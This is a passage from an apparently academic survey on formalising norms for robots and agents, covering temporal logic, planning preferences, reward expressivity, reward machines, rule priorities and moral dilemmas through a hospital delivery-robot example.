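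A permission can also serve as an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the robot must not enter the ward corridor but may do so while the tunnel is closed. In standard deontic logic, P ward is defined as ¬O¬ward, which contradicts the ban, O¬ward, once the tunnel closes. The language therefore needs a way to suspend the ban while the tunnel is closed. The permission does not oblige the robot to enter, so the robot may also wait.

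Exceptions and contrary-to-duty rules can apply to situations that look the same. In a set of cottage rules that Parent and van der Torre discuss, fences are forbidden, any fence built anyway must be white, and a cottage with a dog must have a white fence. A white fence is therefore a violation only if there is no dog. If the robot's program treats the closed tunnel as a contrary-to-duty case, the robot will report a violation every time it makes a permitted detour. Treating a contrary-to-duty rule as an exception is more dangerous, because it turns "if you enter the ward, drive slowly" into permission to enter whenever the robot drives slowly.

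## Preferences and rules about sequences of actions

The hospital's rules so far describe a trip as a whole, by its route, its speed and whether the robot gives notice. Other rules depend on when things happen. "Never be in the ward corridor while staff are moving patients" applies to every moment of the day, and "deliver before recharging" concerns the order of two events. To apply such rules, the robot needs a description of each moment, called a state, and a sequence of states, called a run. There are far more possible runs than single outcomes. If three yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 8 possible states and 8⁶ = 262,144 possible runs of six states.

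### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, adds operators for time to propositional logic:

- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state;
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state;
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state;
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

The hospital can use them to write three requirements:

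1. The robot is never in the ward corridor while staff are moving patients: G ¬(ward ∧ moving).
2. The robot delivers before it recharges: ¬recharging U delivery.
3. Every request eventually leads to a delivery: G(request → F delivery).

Here is a short run to test them on.

| State | Robot's location | Staff moving patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pharmacy | no | request |
| 1 | ward corridor | no | none |
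| 2 | ward corridor | yes | none |
| 3 | ward corridor | no | delivery |
| 4 | charging dock | no | recharging |
| 5 | charging dock | no | recharging, new request |

The run violates the first requirement in state 2, although the corridor was quiet when the robot entered it. If the hospital objects only to robots that drive in among the patients, it should write G ¬(¬ward ∧ X(ward ∧ moving)). The run satisfies this formula, but so would one in which the robot stays in the corridor all day and blocks every bed.

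The second requirement holds, because the delivery comes in state 3 and the robot doesn't recharge before then. But "until" also requires the delivery to happen at some point, so a robot that never recharges and never delivers violates the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, wrote a similar rule for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. The robot must not talk to people who are speaking, which they express as staying silent until the person stops. If the person never stops, the formula is false even if the robot stays silent. The formula G(speaking → ¬talk) avoids this problem.

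The third requirement is still open. The delivery in state 3 fulfills the first request, but no delivery has yet fulfilled the one in state 5. If the run ends there, the formula is false. If the robot continues, the formula could still turn out true or false. A log can show that a robot broke a ban, but a log of an unfinished run can't show that a delivery will never come, so a hospital that wants to catch late deliveries has to set a deadline.

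### Scoring plans by the rules they violate

An LTL formula only separates the runs that satisfy it from those that don't. To rank runs, a designer can attach weights to several formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz give a weight of 40,000 to not letting people get hurt, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, 5 to not interrupting and 1 to keeping the rooms clean. These weights are the penalties their robot incurs for suspending a rule when it cannot follow all the rules.

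The planning language PDDL3 uses weights in a similar way. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to a goal, and PDDL is the standard language for describing such problems in planning competitions. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe an extension with constraints on the whole run, including:

- *always* and *sometime*, which correspond to G and F;
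- *at-most-once*, which allows a condition to hold during only one unbroken stretch;
- *sometime-before*, which requires one condition to have held before another does;
- *always-within*, which sets a deadline, as in "whenever the battery is low, be at the dock within ten minutes".

The *sometime-before* operator can express the rule that a robot must deliver before recharging, without requiring a delivery if the robot never recharges. The language has no "next" operator because actions can overlap in time and the next change of state may be unrelated to the rule.

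A designer can make any of these constraints soft by labelling it a preference. The planner then counts the violations of each preference, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results to other quantities it should minimize, such as time. Suppose the tunnel is closed and staff will be moving patients along the ward corridor for the next 15 minutes. The robot has to make one delivery, which takes 6 minutes, and recharge once, which takes 15. The hospital scores each plan by its length in minutes, plus 10 if the robot is ever among the patients and 4 if it recharges before delivering.

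| Plan | Minutes | Among patients | Recharges first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, recharge | 21 | yes | no | 21 + 10 = 31 |
| Recharge, deliver | 21 | no | yes | 21 + 4 = **25** |
| Wait, deliver, recharge | 36 | no | no | 36 |

The planner chooses the second plan. If the hospital decides that prompt deliveries matter more and raises the 4 to 12, the second plan's total rises to 33, and the planner instead chooses the plan in which the robot drives in among the patients.

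As with the penalty for fast driving in the ward, a weight puts a constraint ahead of time only if it exceeds any cost the robot could incur. For cases where nobody knows that limit, Gerevini and Long suggest a formula in which time never adds as much as one violation:

number of violations + 1 − 1/(total time)

The third plan then scores 0 + 1 − 1/36 ≈ 0.97 and the other two each score 1 + 1 − 1/21 ≈ 1.95, so the robot waits. This works as long as every plan takes at least one unit of time.

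The number of violations also depends on how the designer phrases a preference. In an example by Gerevini and Long, a single preference that all tourists visit Paris is violated only once, however many of them don't go. With a separate preference for each tourist, the penalty grows with the number who don't go. PDDL3 does not measure how serious a violation is, so a robot that spends a second among the patients gets the same penalty as one that stays for ten minutes.

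Planners that don't support such constraints can still solve problems that contain them. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) translates a problem with constraints on the run into an equivalent one without them. The rule about recharging, for example, can be replaced by adding a fact "has delivered" to the state and making it a condition for recharging.

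### Ranked temporal preferences

Weights on violations are an awkward way to express a first, second and third choice. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, let the user list temporal formulas in order, each with a value from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (not satisfied at all). A plan gets the value of the first formula it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.

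In their example, Claire is tired and hungry. Her food list is pizza (0), spaghetti (0.4) and crêpes (0.5). Her list of ways to get dinner is takeaway (0), cooking with what is in the house (0.2), a restaurant (0.7) and cooking after a trip to the shop (0.9). Suppose she can either make crêpes with ingredients she already has or go out for pizza.

| How the lists combine | Crêpes at home | Pizza in a restaurant | Better plan |
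|---|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 0.5 | 0 | pizza |
| Effort alone | 0.2 | 0.7 | crêpes |
| Both should be satisfied (maximum) | 0.5 | 0.7 | crêpes |
| Either is enough (minimum) | 0.2 | 0 | pizza |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.7 | tie |
| Food first, effort to break ties | 0.5, then 0.2 | 0, then 0.7 | pizza |

Claire must therefore choose a way to combine her two lists before they determine her dinner. Like weighted formulas, each of these methods ranks every plan against every other, allowing ties. Bienvenu et al. (2011) note that the language can express norms as well as preferences. Its grades can even be words such as "good" or "bad", though these can't be summed.

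### What a reward function cannot express

Many robots learn by trial and error instead of following a plan. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each step. It looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the standard setting the reward is Markov, which means that it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows) and not on anything earlier. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximizing such a total captures everything we mean by goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their account, the meaning of a reward function is the ordering of policies that it produces,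 so one can ask which orderings rewards are able to express.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether Markov rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of runs. For each kind, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward can express it. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Any direction is acceptable, so whether a step is right depends on the other steps.

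The smallest case has two states and two actions. Suppose the robot has to pick up blood samples from a shelf in the tunnel and another in the ward corridor during one round trip. It can go out through the tunnel and back through the ward, or the other way round, but it must not use the same route twice. In LTL this is simply F tunnel ∧ F ward. No Markov reward makes both acceptable trips better than both unacceptable ones:

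1. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for going out by the tunnel and by the ward, and *c* and *d* those for coming back by the tunnel and by the ward.
2. The acceptable trips are worth *a* + γ*d* and *b* + γ*c*.
3. The unacceptable trips are worth *a* + γ*c* and *b* + γ*d*.
4. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + γ(*c* + *d*).
5. If each acceptable trip were worth more than each unacceptable one, the first pair would have the larger sum, which contradicts step 4.

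The proof covers all three kinds of task because each policy here produces exactly one run. The hospital might reward only one of the acceptable trips, with *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0. The robot then goes out by the tunnel and back by the ward. But if the tunnel is closed on the way out and open again on the way back, the robot takes the ward both times and misses the samples in the tunnel.

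Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy leads to each step. Each preference for one policy over another therefore becomes a linear inequality, and a standard solver can handle all the inequalities together. They ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward tested in one hospital may need rewriting for another.

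### Reward machines

The robot's difficulty is that, at the start of the return trip, the state does not record how the robot got there. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple way of constructing states resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. A reward machine does this systematically. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, the machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and determines the reward at each step. The hospital's machine needs three states besides the end:

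| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | out by the tunnel | tunnel used | 0 |
| start | out by the ward | ward used | 0 |
| tunnel used | back by the ward | end | 1 |
| tunnel used | back by the tunnel | end | 0 |
| ward used | back by the tunnel | end | 1 |
| ward used | back by the ward | end | 0 |

The robot now earns 1 or 0 for coming back by the ward, depending on which way it went out. Although this reward is not Markov in the robot's original states, it is Markov in pairs of a robot state and a machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms work on the pairs. There are more pairs than original states, which by itself would slow learning, so Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent use each experience several times. In their example, a robot must bring coffee to an office. If it reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can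 work out what the same step would have earned with coffee, so it learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee machine.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. Suppose the robot should collect exactly as many empty trays as it has delivered full ones. A machine with *k* states must be in the same state after two different numbers of deliveries between 0 and *k*, say three and five. It then gives the same reward for collecting three empty trays in both cases, and one of those rewards is wrong. If the robot never delivers more than ten trays, a large enough machine can keep the count.

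*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the top item. In the paper's example, an agent searches a maze for treasure and then has to retrace its path to the exit. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it rewards the agent for reversing the move on top of the stack. The machine can also use the stack to match full trays with empty ones.

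More memory makes learning harder. With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, the stack can have 1,398,101 possible contents, and a policy that depends on the whole stack needs an entry for each of them in every state. A policy that depends only on the top item needs just five entries per state, and in the maze the top item is enough. Machines with two or more unlimited counters can recognize any pattern that a computer program can, but Varricchione and colleagues point out that the policies can again become very large. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines the reward on the complete run. This allows tasks with matching counts, but the reward usually can't be divided among individual steps.

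### Tasks that never end

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express every LTL formula about finite runs. A patrol, however, has no last state. In LTL, "keep returning to the ward for ever" is written G F ward. A robot that visits the ward every hour for a century and then stops earns almost the same discounted total reward as one that never stops, but it violates the formula. A robot that idles for a century and then keeps returning to the ward for ever satisfies the formula, even though its visits start too late to be useful to the hospital.

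According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), Alur and others proved in 2022 that no robust translation turns every LTL formula into discounted rewards while preserving the best policies. Le and others showed in 2024 that LTL formulas can be translated into long-run average reward. However, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) explains that for LTL in general, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance, unless it knows something about the environment, such as the smallest probability of any event. For example, a door that jams once in a million trips can ruin an endless patrol, but a robot that has made a thousand trips has probably never seen it jam.

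Rewards can also express some preferences that LTL cannot. In a building where nothing happens by chance, a fixed policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can sort such policies into only two groups, while a reward can rank three routes as first, second and third. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives and proved that LTL, reward machines and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. They suspect that the most expressive languages they compared are too hard to optimize in general.

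Absolute bans are hard to represent for a different reason. As Abel and Ho report, Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when these satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about timing. One of the four, continuity, implies that a small enough risk of a terrible result is worth taking for a sufficiently likely gain. A hospital that won't accept any risk of a collision for the sake of speed rejects this axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that such preferences need a list of rewards in lexicographic order, here with avoiding collisions ranked before speed.

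Using several rewards can also help with the blood samples. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several dimensions can characterize any set of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases. The hospital could keep one score for using the tunnel and another for using the ward, and accept only trips that score on both. It could then judge a trip correctly even if the robot doesn't remember its outward route, but the robot would still need that memory to choose the right way back if the tunnel closed unexpectedly.

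## Priorities between conflicting rules

People write a hospital's rules at different times and for different reasons, so the rules will sometimes conflict. A priority is a ranking that determines which rule prevails. According to *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011), such a ranking is transitive, like a preference relation, and asymmetric, so two rules can't each rank above the other. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

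### Priority and weight

A weight, unlike a priority, lets an agent trade one rule against another. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. The agent gains 18 points for organizing a survivors' camp. It loses 5 points for building a shelter too soon after a shock, and 10 for failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison in it. If it can organize the camp only by building the shelter too soon, it still gains 13 points overall. It would also rather break the water rule once than the shelter rule three times, since 10 is less than 15.

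Under a strict ranking with the water rule on top, the agent would break the shelter rule any number of times to avoid breaking the water rule once. *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* describes this kind of precedence as absolute. A ranking is easier to write than a set of weights, because nobody has to decide how much worse poisoned water is than an unsafe shelter. But the ranking also applies in lopsided cases that whoever wrote it never considered.

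### Authority, recency and specificity

Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, lists three common grounds for ranking rules, which lawyers know by Latin names:

- authority (*lex superior*): the rule from the higher authority prevails;
- recency (*lex posterior*): the later rule prevails;
- specificity (*lex specialis*): the rule for the narrower case prevails.

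To use the first two grounds, a program has to know who made each rule and when. It can sometimes work out specificity from the rules themselves. Suppose the tunnel is normally open, deliveries are normally on time, and deliveries are normally late when the tunnel is not open. The third rule applies only when the first is violated. The method in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* therefore ranks the third rule above the other two, and the robot expects a late delivery when the tunnel is closed.

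The three grounds can support different rules. Suppose the hospital's director bans the robot from the ward corridor, and a head nurse later lets the robot use the corridor while the tunnel is closed. The permission is more recent and more specific, but the ban comes from a higher authority.

Recency and specificity can also conflict when both rules come from the same person. In an example from *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), Karli tells a software agent, "You must share my health conditions with my children." Later she says, "Do not share my medical records." The agent should now tell the children nothing if the later rule takes priority, but it should keep them informed if the more specific rule does, because the children are then an exception. The agent can't tell from Karli's words which she meant.

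### How AOPL reaches a verdict

*Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) introduced AOPL, a language for stating rules and the priorities between them. The expression permitted(*e*) means that the agent may perform action *e*, obl(*e*) means that it must, and obl(¬*e*) means that it must refrain from *e*. A strict rule applies whenever its condition holds. A defeasible rule has a label and the word "normally", and other rules can override it. The statement prefer(d2, d1) gives rule d2 priority over rule d1.

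Suppose the hospital decides that the head nurse's permission should prevail. Standard deontic logic could not express this exception without contradiction, but AOPL can:

- d1: normally ¬permitted(enter)
- d2: normally permitted(enter) if closed
- prefer(d2, d1)

Here "enter" means entering the ward corridor, and "closed" means the tunnel is closed. AOPL gets its meaning from a translation into answer set programming (ASP), in which each solution is a consistent set of conclusions called an answer set. The arrow means "if". Putting "not" before a statement means that the answer set does not contain it, whereas ¬ means that the statement is false. The expression ab(d1), in which "ab" is short for "abnormal", switches off rule d1.

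1. ¬permitted(enter) ← not ab(d1), not permitted(enter)
2. permitted(enter) ← closed, not ab(d2), not ¬permitted(enter)
3. ab(d1) ← closed

When the tunnel is closed, the program reasons as follows:

1. Line 3 yields ab(d1).
2. Line 1 requires the absence of ab(d1), so it yields nothing.
3. No line yields ab(d2), and no line now yields ¬permitted(enter), so line 2 yields permitted(enter).

The robot may enter. When the tunnel is open, lines 2 and 3 do not apply, and line 1 forbids entry. If the hospital adds a strict ban on entering while staff are moving patients, that ban yields ¬permitted(enter) whenever its condition holds. This blocks line 2, so a strict rule overrides a defeasible one without a *prefer* statement.

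### Inconsistent and ambiguous policies

A policy is consistent if it has at least one answer set in every possible state of the world, and categorical if it has exactly one. Whether the hospital's two rules form a consistent or categorical policy depends on how the hospital writes them.

| How the hospital writes the two rules | Answer sets when the tunnel is closed | The policy is |
|---|---|---|
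| Both strict | none | inconsistent |
| Both defeasible, no priority | two: one permits entry, the other forbids it | consistent but ambiguous |
| Both defeasible, with prefer(d2, d1) | one, which permits entry | categorical |

An ambiguous policy has two coherent readings, and nothing in it shows which one the hospital meant, so the robot is not free to choose between them. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, which extends AOPL with penalties, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) regard ambiguity as a sign of a badly written policy.

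People often write a general rule and its exception as if both were strict. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, discusses Gelfond and Lobo's example, in which a military officer may not command a mission that he or she authorized, but a colonel may. A literal translation of these rules is inconsistent for a colonel who has authorized a mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that both rules were defeasible and gave the rule about colonels priority. Inclezan objects that the engineer who makes such an assumption may know less about the subject than the person who wrote the rules, and that the approach does not scale to long policies. Her framework instead links each formal rule to its original English sentence, then shows the policy writer which two sentences conflict and which facts cause the conflict.

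Inclezan adds that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it. An officer who authorized the mission and then receives the order must do what the first rule forbids. AOPL does not treat this as a contradiction because it handles permissions and obligations separately, so the answer set contains both obl(command) and ¬permitted(command). In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) changed the translation so that such a policy counts as inconsistent. Inclezan's later framework instead reports the conflict to the policy's author at the highest of three levels of urgency. The second level is for a duty to refrain from something permitted, and the third is for a duty to do something that the policy neither permits nor forbids.

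The hospital's rules about messages can produce the same conflict. Suppose the hospital writes the duty to give notice as obl(notify) and the ban on messaging a busy nurse as ¬permitted(notify). As Tummala and Inclezan describe it, *prefer* ranks obligations only against other obligations, and permissions and prohibitions only against each other, so it cannot rank this pair. If the hospital writes the ban as obl(¬notify) instead, it can give the ban priority.

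### The order puzzle

Even a complete ranking does not always determine what an agent should do. A well-known example is the order puzzle, which John Horty has discussed. In the version that Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, quote, Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers, here from the lowest rank to the highest:

- The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that "during the winter, the heat should be turned on".
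- The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that "during the winter, the window should not be opened".
- The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders that "whenever the heat is on, the window should be opened".

It is winter, and the heat is off. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition holds and that does not contradict an earlier step:

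1. The Colonel's order does not apply yet, so O'Reilly follows the Major and keeps the window closed.
2. He follows the Captain and turns on the heat.
3. The Colonel's order now applies, but it contradicts step 1, so O'Reilly ignores it.

*Reduction* guesses the final result and checks it. Suppose it guesses that the heat is on and the window is open. The conditions of all three orders then hold, so the procedure drops the conditions and applies the orders by rank. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's fails because it contradicts the Colonel's, and the Captain's turns on the heat. The result matches the guess. The guess "heat on, window closed" fails the check because the Colonel's order would open the window.

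*Optimization* goes down the ranking and keeps each order that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders but drops the Captain's, because adding it would require the window to be both open and closed.

A hospital robot faces the same puzzle if, during a medication round, a porter tells it to use the ward corridor, the head nurse forbids messages, and the director requires a message whenever a robot is in the corridor.

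| Procedure | O'Reilly | The robot | Whose order is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heat on, window closed | uses the corridor without a message | the Colonel's, the director's |
| Reduction | heat on, window open | uses the corridor and sends a message | the Major's, the head nurse's |
| Optimization | window closed, no instruction about the heat | sends no message, no instruction about the route | the Captain's, the porter's, if the agent avoids the conflict |

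The argument for Greedy is that O'Reilly never passes over an applicable order in favor of a weaker one. The argument for Reduction is that once the heat is on, the Colonel's and the Major's orders about the window conflict, and the Colonel outranks the Major. Both procedures are also consistent with the fact that nobody has ordered O'Reilly to leave the heat off.

Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, uses a case with the same structure to argue for dropping the lowest-ranked order. Your mother says that if you drink, you must not drive. Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you must drive. An acquaintance says that if you go, you must have a drink with them. Your mother matters most to you and the acquaintance least. Hansen thinks it is clear that you should drive and refuse the drink.

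Hansen's answer is the most convincing as long as the agent can still avoid the conflict. The two stronger orders conflict only if the agent obeys the weakest one, so obeying it means breaking a more important order. But Optimization only instructs O'Reilly to keep the window closed. It gives no instruction about the heat, so he could turn it on and break the Colonel's order. Liao and colleagues deliberately leave implied instructions, such as keeping the heat off, out of their system. A robot using Optimization would therefore also need to check whether a planned action triggers an order that it could not then obey.

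If the heat is already on, O'Reilly should open the window under all three procedures. Their results differ only when the heat is initially off.

In AOPL, the result depends on which priorities O'Reilly writes down. Suppose he ranks only the Colonel's order above the Major's, since these two contradict each other. He turns on the heat while the window is closed, and then has to open the window, as under Reduction. If he also ranks the Major's order above the Captain's, *prefer* switches off the Captain's order whenever the Major's condition holds, even though these two orders don't contradict each other. The heat then stays off all winter and the window stays closed, as Hansen recommends. An author who enters a complete chain of command into AOPL may therefore switch off rules that don't conflict with any others.

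Other ways of adding priorities to ASP give further answers. *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs* does not let a lower-ranking rule trigger or defeat a higher-ranking one. This leaves O'Reilly with no acceptable answer set in the original puzzle, where the heat is off at first. Once the Captain's order turns the heat on, either that order triggers the Colonel's or the Major's order defeats the Colonel's. Both are ruled out because the Captain's and Major's orders rank below the Colonel's. *Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered Logic Programs* describes a similar disagreement about evidence. The most certain fact is that a room is dark, followed by a rule that the light is on if there is power, and then by an assumption that there is power. One method concludes that the power is off, while another keeps the assumption and gives up the stronger rule.

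### Rules as arguments

In formal argumentation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Dung, a program treats rules or chains of rules as arguments that can attack one another. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A set defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

O'Reilly has an argument for opening the window, based on the Captain's and Colonel's orders, and an argument for keeping it closed, based on the Major's order alone. The two arguments attack each other, and the stronger one wins. Suppose the Captain's order has strength 1, the Major's 2 and the Colonel's 3. The argument for opening the window wins by 3 to 2 if a chain is as strong as its last link, but loses by 1 to 2 if a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Liao and colleagues show that, when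 all the rules form a single ranking, the last-link principle gives the same results as Reduction and the weakest-link principle the same as Greedy. To reproduce Optimization, they have to reject every argument that uses a dropped order. Argumentation therefore doesn't settle the puzzle, but it shows that Greedy and Reduction differ in how they measure the strength of a chain.

Argumentation also differs from AOPL when an exception has its own exception. Suppose the robot must give notice in the ward, must not message a nurse who is handing out medication, and is exempt from that ban in an emergency. Each rule has priority over the one before it. In an emergency during a medication round, the exemption defeats the ban, so the original duty stands and the robot gives notice. In AOPL, the ban still switches off the duty, because *prefer* depends only on whether the ban's condition holds, not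 on whether another rule has overridden the ban. The robot is then neither required nor forbidden to give notice, and the hospital would need another rule to restore the duty.

Joyce's method, which appeared online in 2025, uses graph colouring to choose between conflicting norms. In one example, a shop worker named Andy has six norms. He must not disclose confidential information to other companies, but must share project information with a partner company. He must answer the phone immediately, but must also serve customers at the register. The other two norms concern going to work and taking days off. The method works in three steps:

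1. Draw a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict.
2. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
3. Compare the groups of norms that share a colour, and keep the group with the most important norms.

No two norms of the same colour conflict, so Andy can follow all the norms of one colour. The designer can measure a norm's importance by authority, recency or specificity. Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard, so Joyce uses faster methods that may need more colours than the minimum. Later versions of the method keep more norms, partly by letting one norm limit another without eliminating it.

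Joyce proves that the chosen set is always admissible, but this is a weak guarantee. Every norm in this system attacks whatever attacks it, so any conflict-free set is admissible, even one containing only Andy's least important norm. The quality of the result therefore depends on the ranking and the colouring. For example, if the program gives confidentiality the same colour as answering the phone, it may never evaluate a set that combines confidentiality with serving customers.

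### Priorities built into the program

Some programs apply a fixed ranking of rules instead of letting the author state one. eFLINT is a language for writing laws, contracts and other norms in a form that software can check. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) reports that a Dutch data-sharing platform uses eFLINT to check exchanges against privacy law and the platform's own rules. The version of eFLINT based on answer set programming (ASP) took about 3.7 seconds to check the most complex of four test scenarios with 1,543 lines of rules.

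eFLINT has no explicit mechanism for ranking norms. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, and in effect ranks prohibitions above permissions and powers above prohibitions. A power is the ability to change people's rights or duties by performing an act, as when signing a purchase agreement creates a duty to pay. If someone signs without permission, eFLINT records a violation, but the duty to pay still arises. People writing rules who want a different ranking have to build it into the rules' conditions. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that a future language should let permissions and prohibitions conflict openly and then rank them, for instance by authority or specificity.

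SocialBot, Olson and colleagues' dialogue agent, also has a fixed ranking, but people can add and revise norms by talking to it. Users tell it what they like and who it may share this information with. By default, it shares nothing. If a permission conflicts with a prohibition, the permission prevails only if it came later and covers nothing outside the prohibition. For example, if a user says "Do not share my medical records" and then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", SocialBot may tell the husband about the prescriptions. If the user gives these instructions in the opposite order, it tells him nothing.

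Under these same rules, SocialBot stops informing Karli's children, because the ban on sharing her medical records came later and covers her health conditions. SocialBot treats "you must share" only as permission to share, so it never shares information on its own initiative.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering every combination of conflict, preference and question in their design. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should refuse to answer, because the permission is not limited to Socrates and so extends beyond the prohibition.

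SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 cases, but the researchers had decided which answers were right. The test shows that the program applies its rules correctly to simple sentences about one kind of action, but not that the rules match what people mean. Plato may well have intended the juice as an exception for Socrates too, and Karli may not have wanted to keep her children uninformed. When recency and specificity conflict, SocialBot could ask its users what they meant, since it already talks to them.

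## Choosing which rule to break

Even with priorities, every action open to a robot can break a rule. Suppose the hospital robot must keep out of the ward corridor while staff are moving patients, and must deliver emergency medicine within ten minutes. If a delivery is due while the tunnel is closed and staff are moving patients through the corridor, the robot has to break one of these rules. Neither rule is an exception to the other, and the hospital has not ranked them.

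One response is to treat the conflict as an error in the rules and have the robot stop, report the problem and wait for someone to correct it. That makes sense if the rules conflict in ordinary use and there is time to rewrite them. But these two rules are compatible on most days, and nobody can foresee every coincidence that makes two reasonable rules conflict. Waiting also breaks the delivery rule. The alternative is to give the robot a way to compare violations.

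The robot may need a way to choose which rule to break even when the rules don't conflict. If delivering the medicine is a goal but not a duty, the robot can obey every rule by staying where it is, but then the patient gets no medicine. Tummala and Inclezan have such cases in mind when they argue that an agent in a rescue operation may have to break some rules. They also want to help policymakers find the weak points of a policy by simulating people, who often break rules when the penalty is small.

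### Do true dilemmas exist?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent is required to do each of two actions and can do either, but not both. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The robot must not push anyone into the water, and it must rescue anyone who falls in. If a crowd stands between the robot and a drowning person, it may be unable to fulfil both duties.

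Not every conflict counts. In a case from Plato, a person has borrowed a weapon and the owner, now out of his mind, wants it back. Many philosophers find this too easy, because protecting people from harm clearly matters more than returning property. In a true dilemma, neither requirement gives way. The usual argument that there are none has these steps:

1. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, but cannot do both.
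2. If it ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, it ought to do both (the principle of agglomeration).
3. So it ought to do both.
4. An agent can do whatever it ought to do ("ought implies can").
5. So it can do both, which contradicts step 1.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject step 2 or step 4. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015) presents an argument for their existence based on guilt. Guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have acted otherwise. After some hard choices, guilt seems appropriate whatever the agent did, so whatever it did, it ought to have acted otherwise. A critic can reply that regret is appropriate in such cases, but not guilt. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* recounts another argument, from Thomas Nagel: values have different sources that cannot always be compared, so some conflicts may have no resolution.

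For the robot on the bridge, the argument about guilt affects the records more than the action. If the case is a true dilemma, the robot violates a duty whatever it does, and its owner may owe somebody an apology. Otherwise, the weaker duty lapses and there is no violation. In either case, the owner can log the overridden duty to track which conflicts recur. Nagel's argument affects design more directly, because a program that gives each violation a number will rank two violations even if they are incomparable.

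*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) defines a dilemma in a way that a program could check. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if each of its actions guarantees that a particular one of them comes true, and no smaller set of those statements has this property. An agent that can only go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob, faces a dilemma. If it can also choose an action that kills one of them at random, it no longer faces a dilemma under this definition, even though someone still dies, because that action guarantees neither Alice's death nor Bob's.

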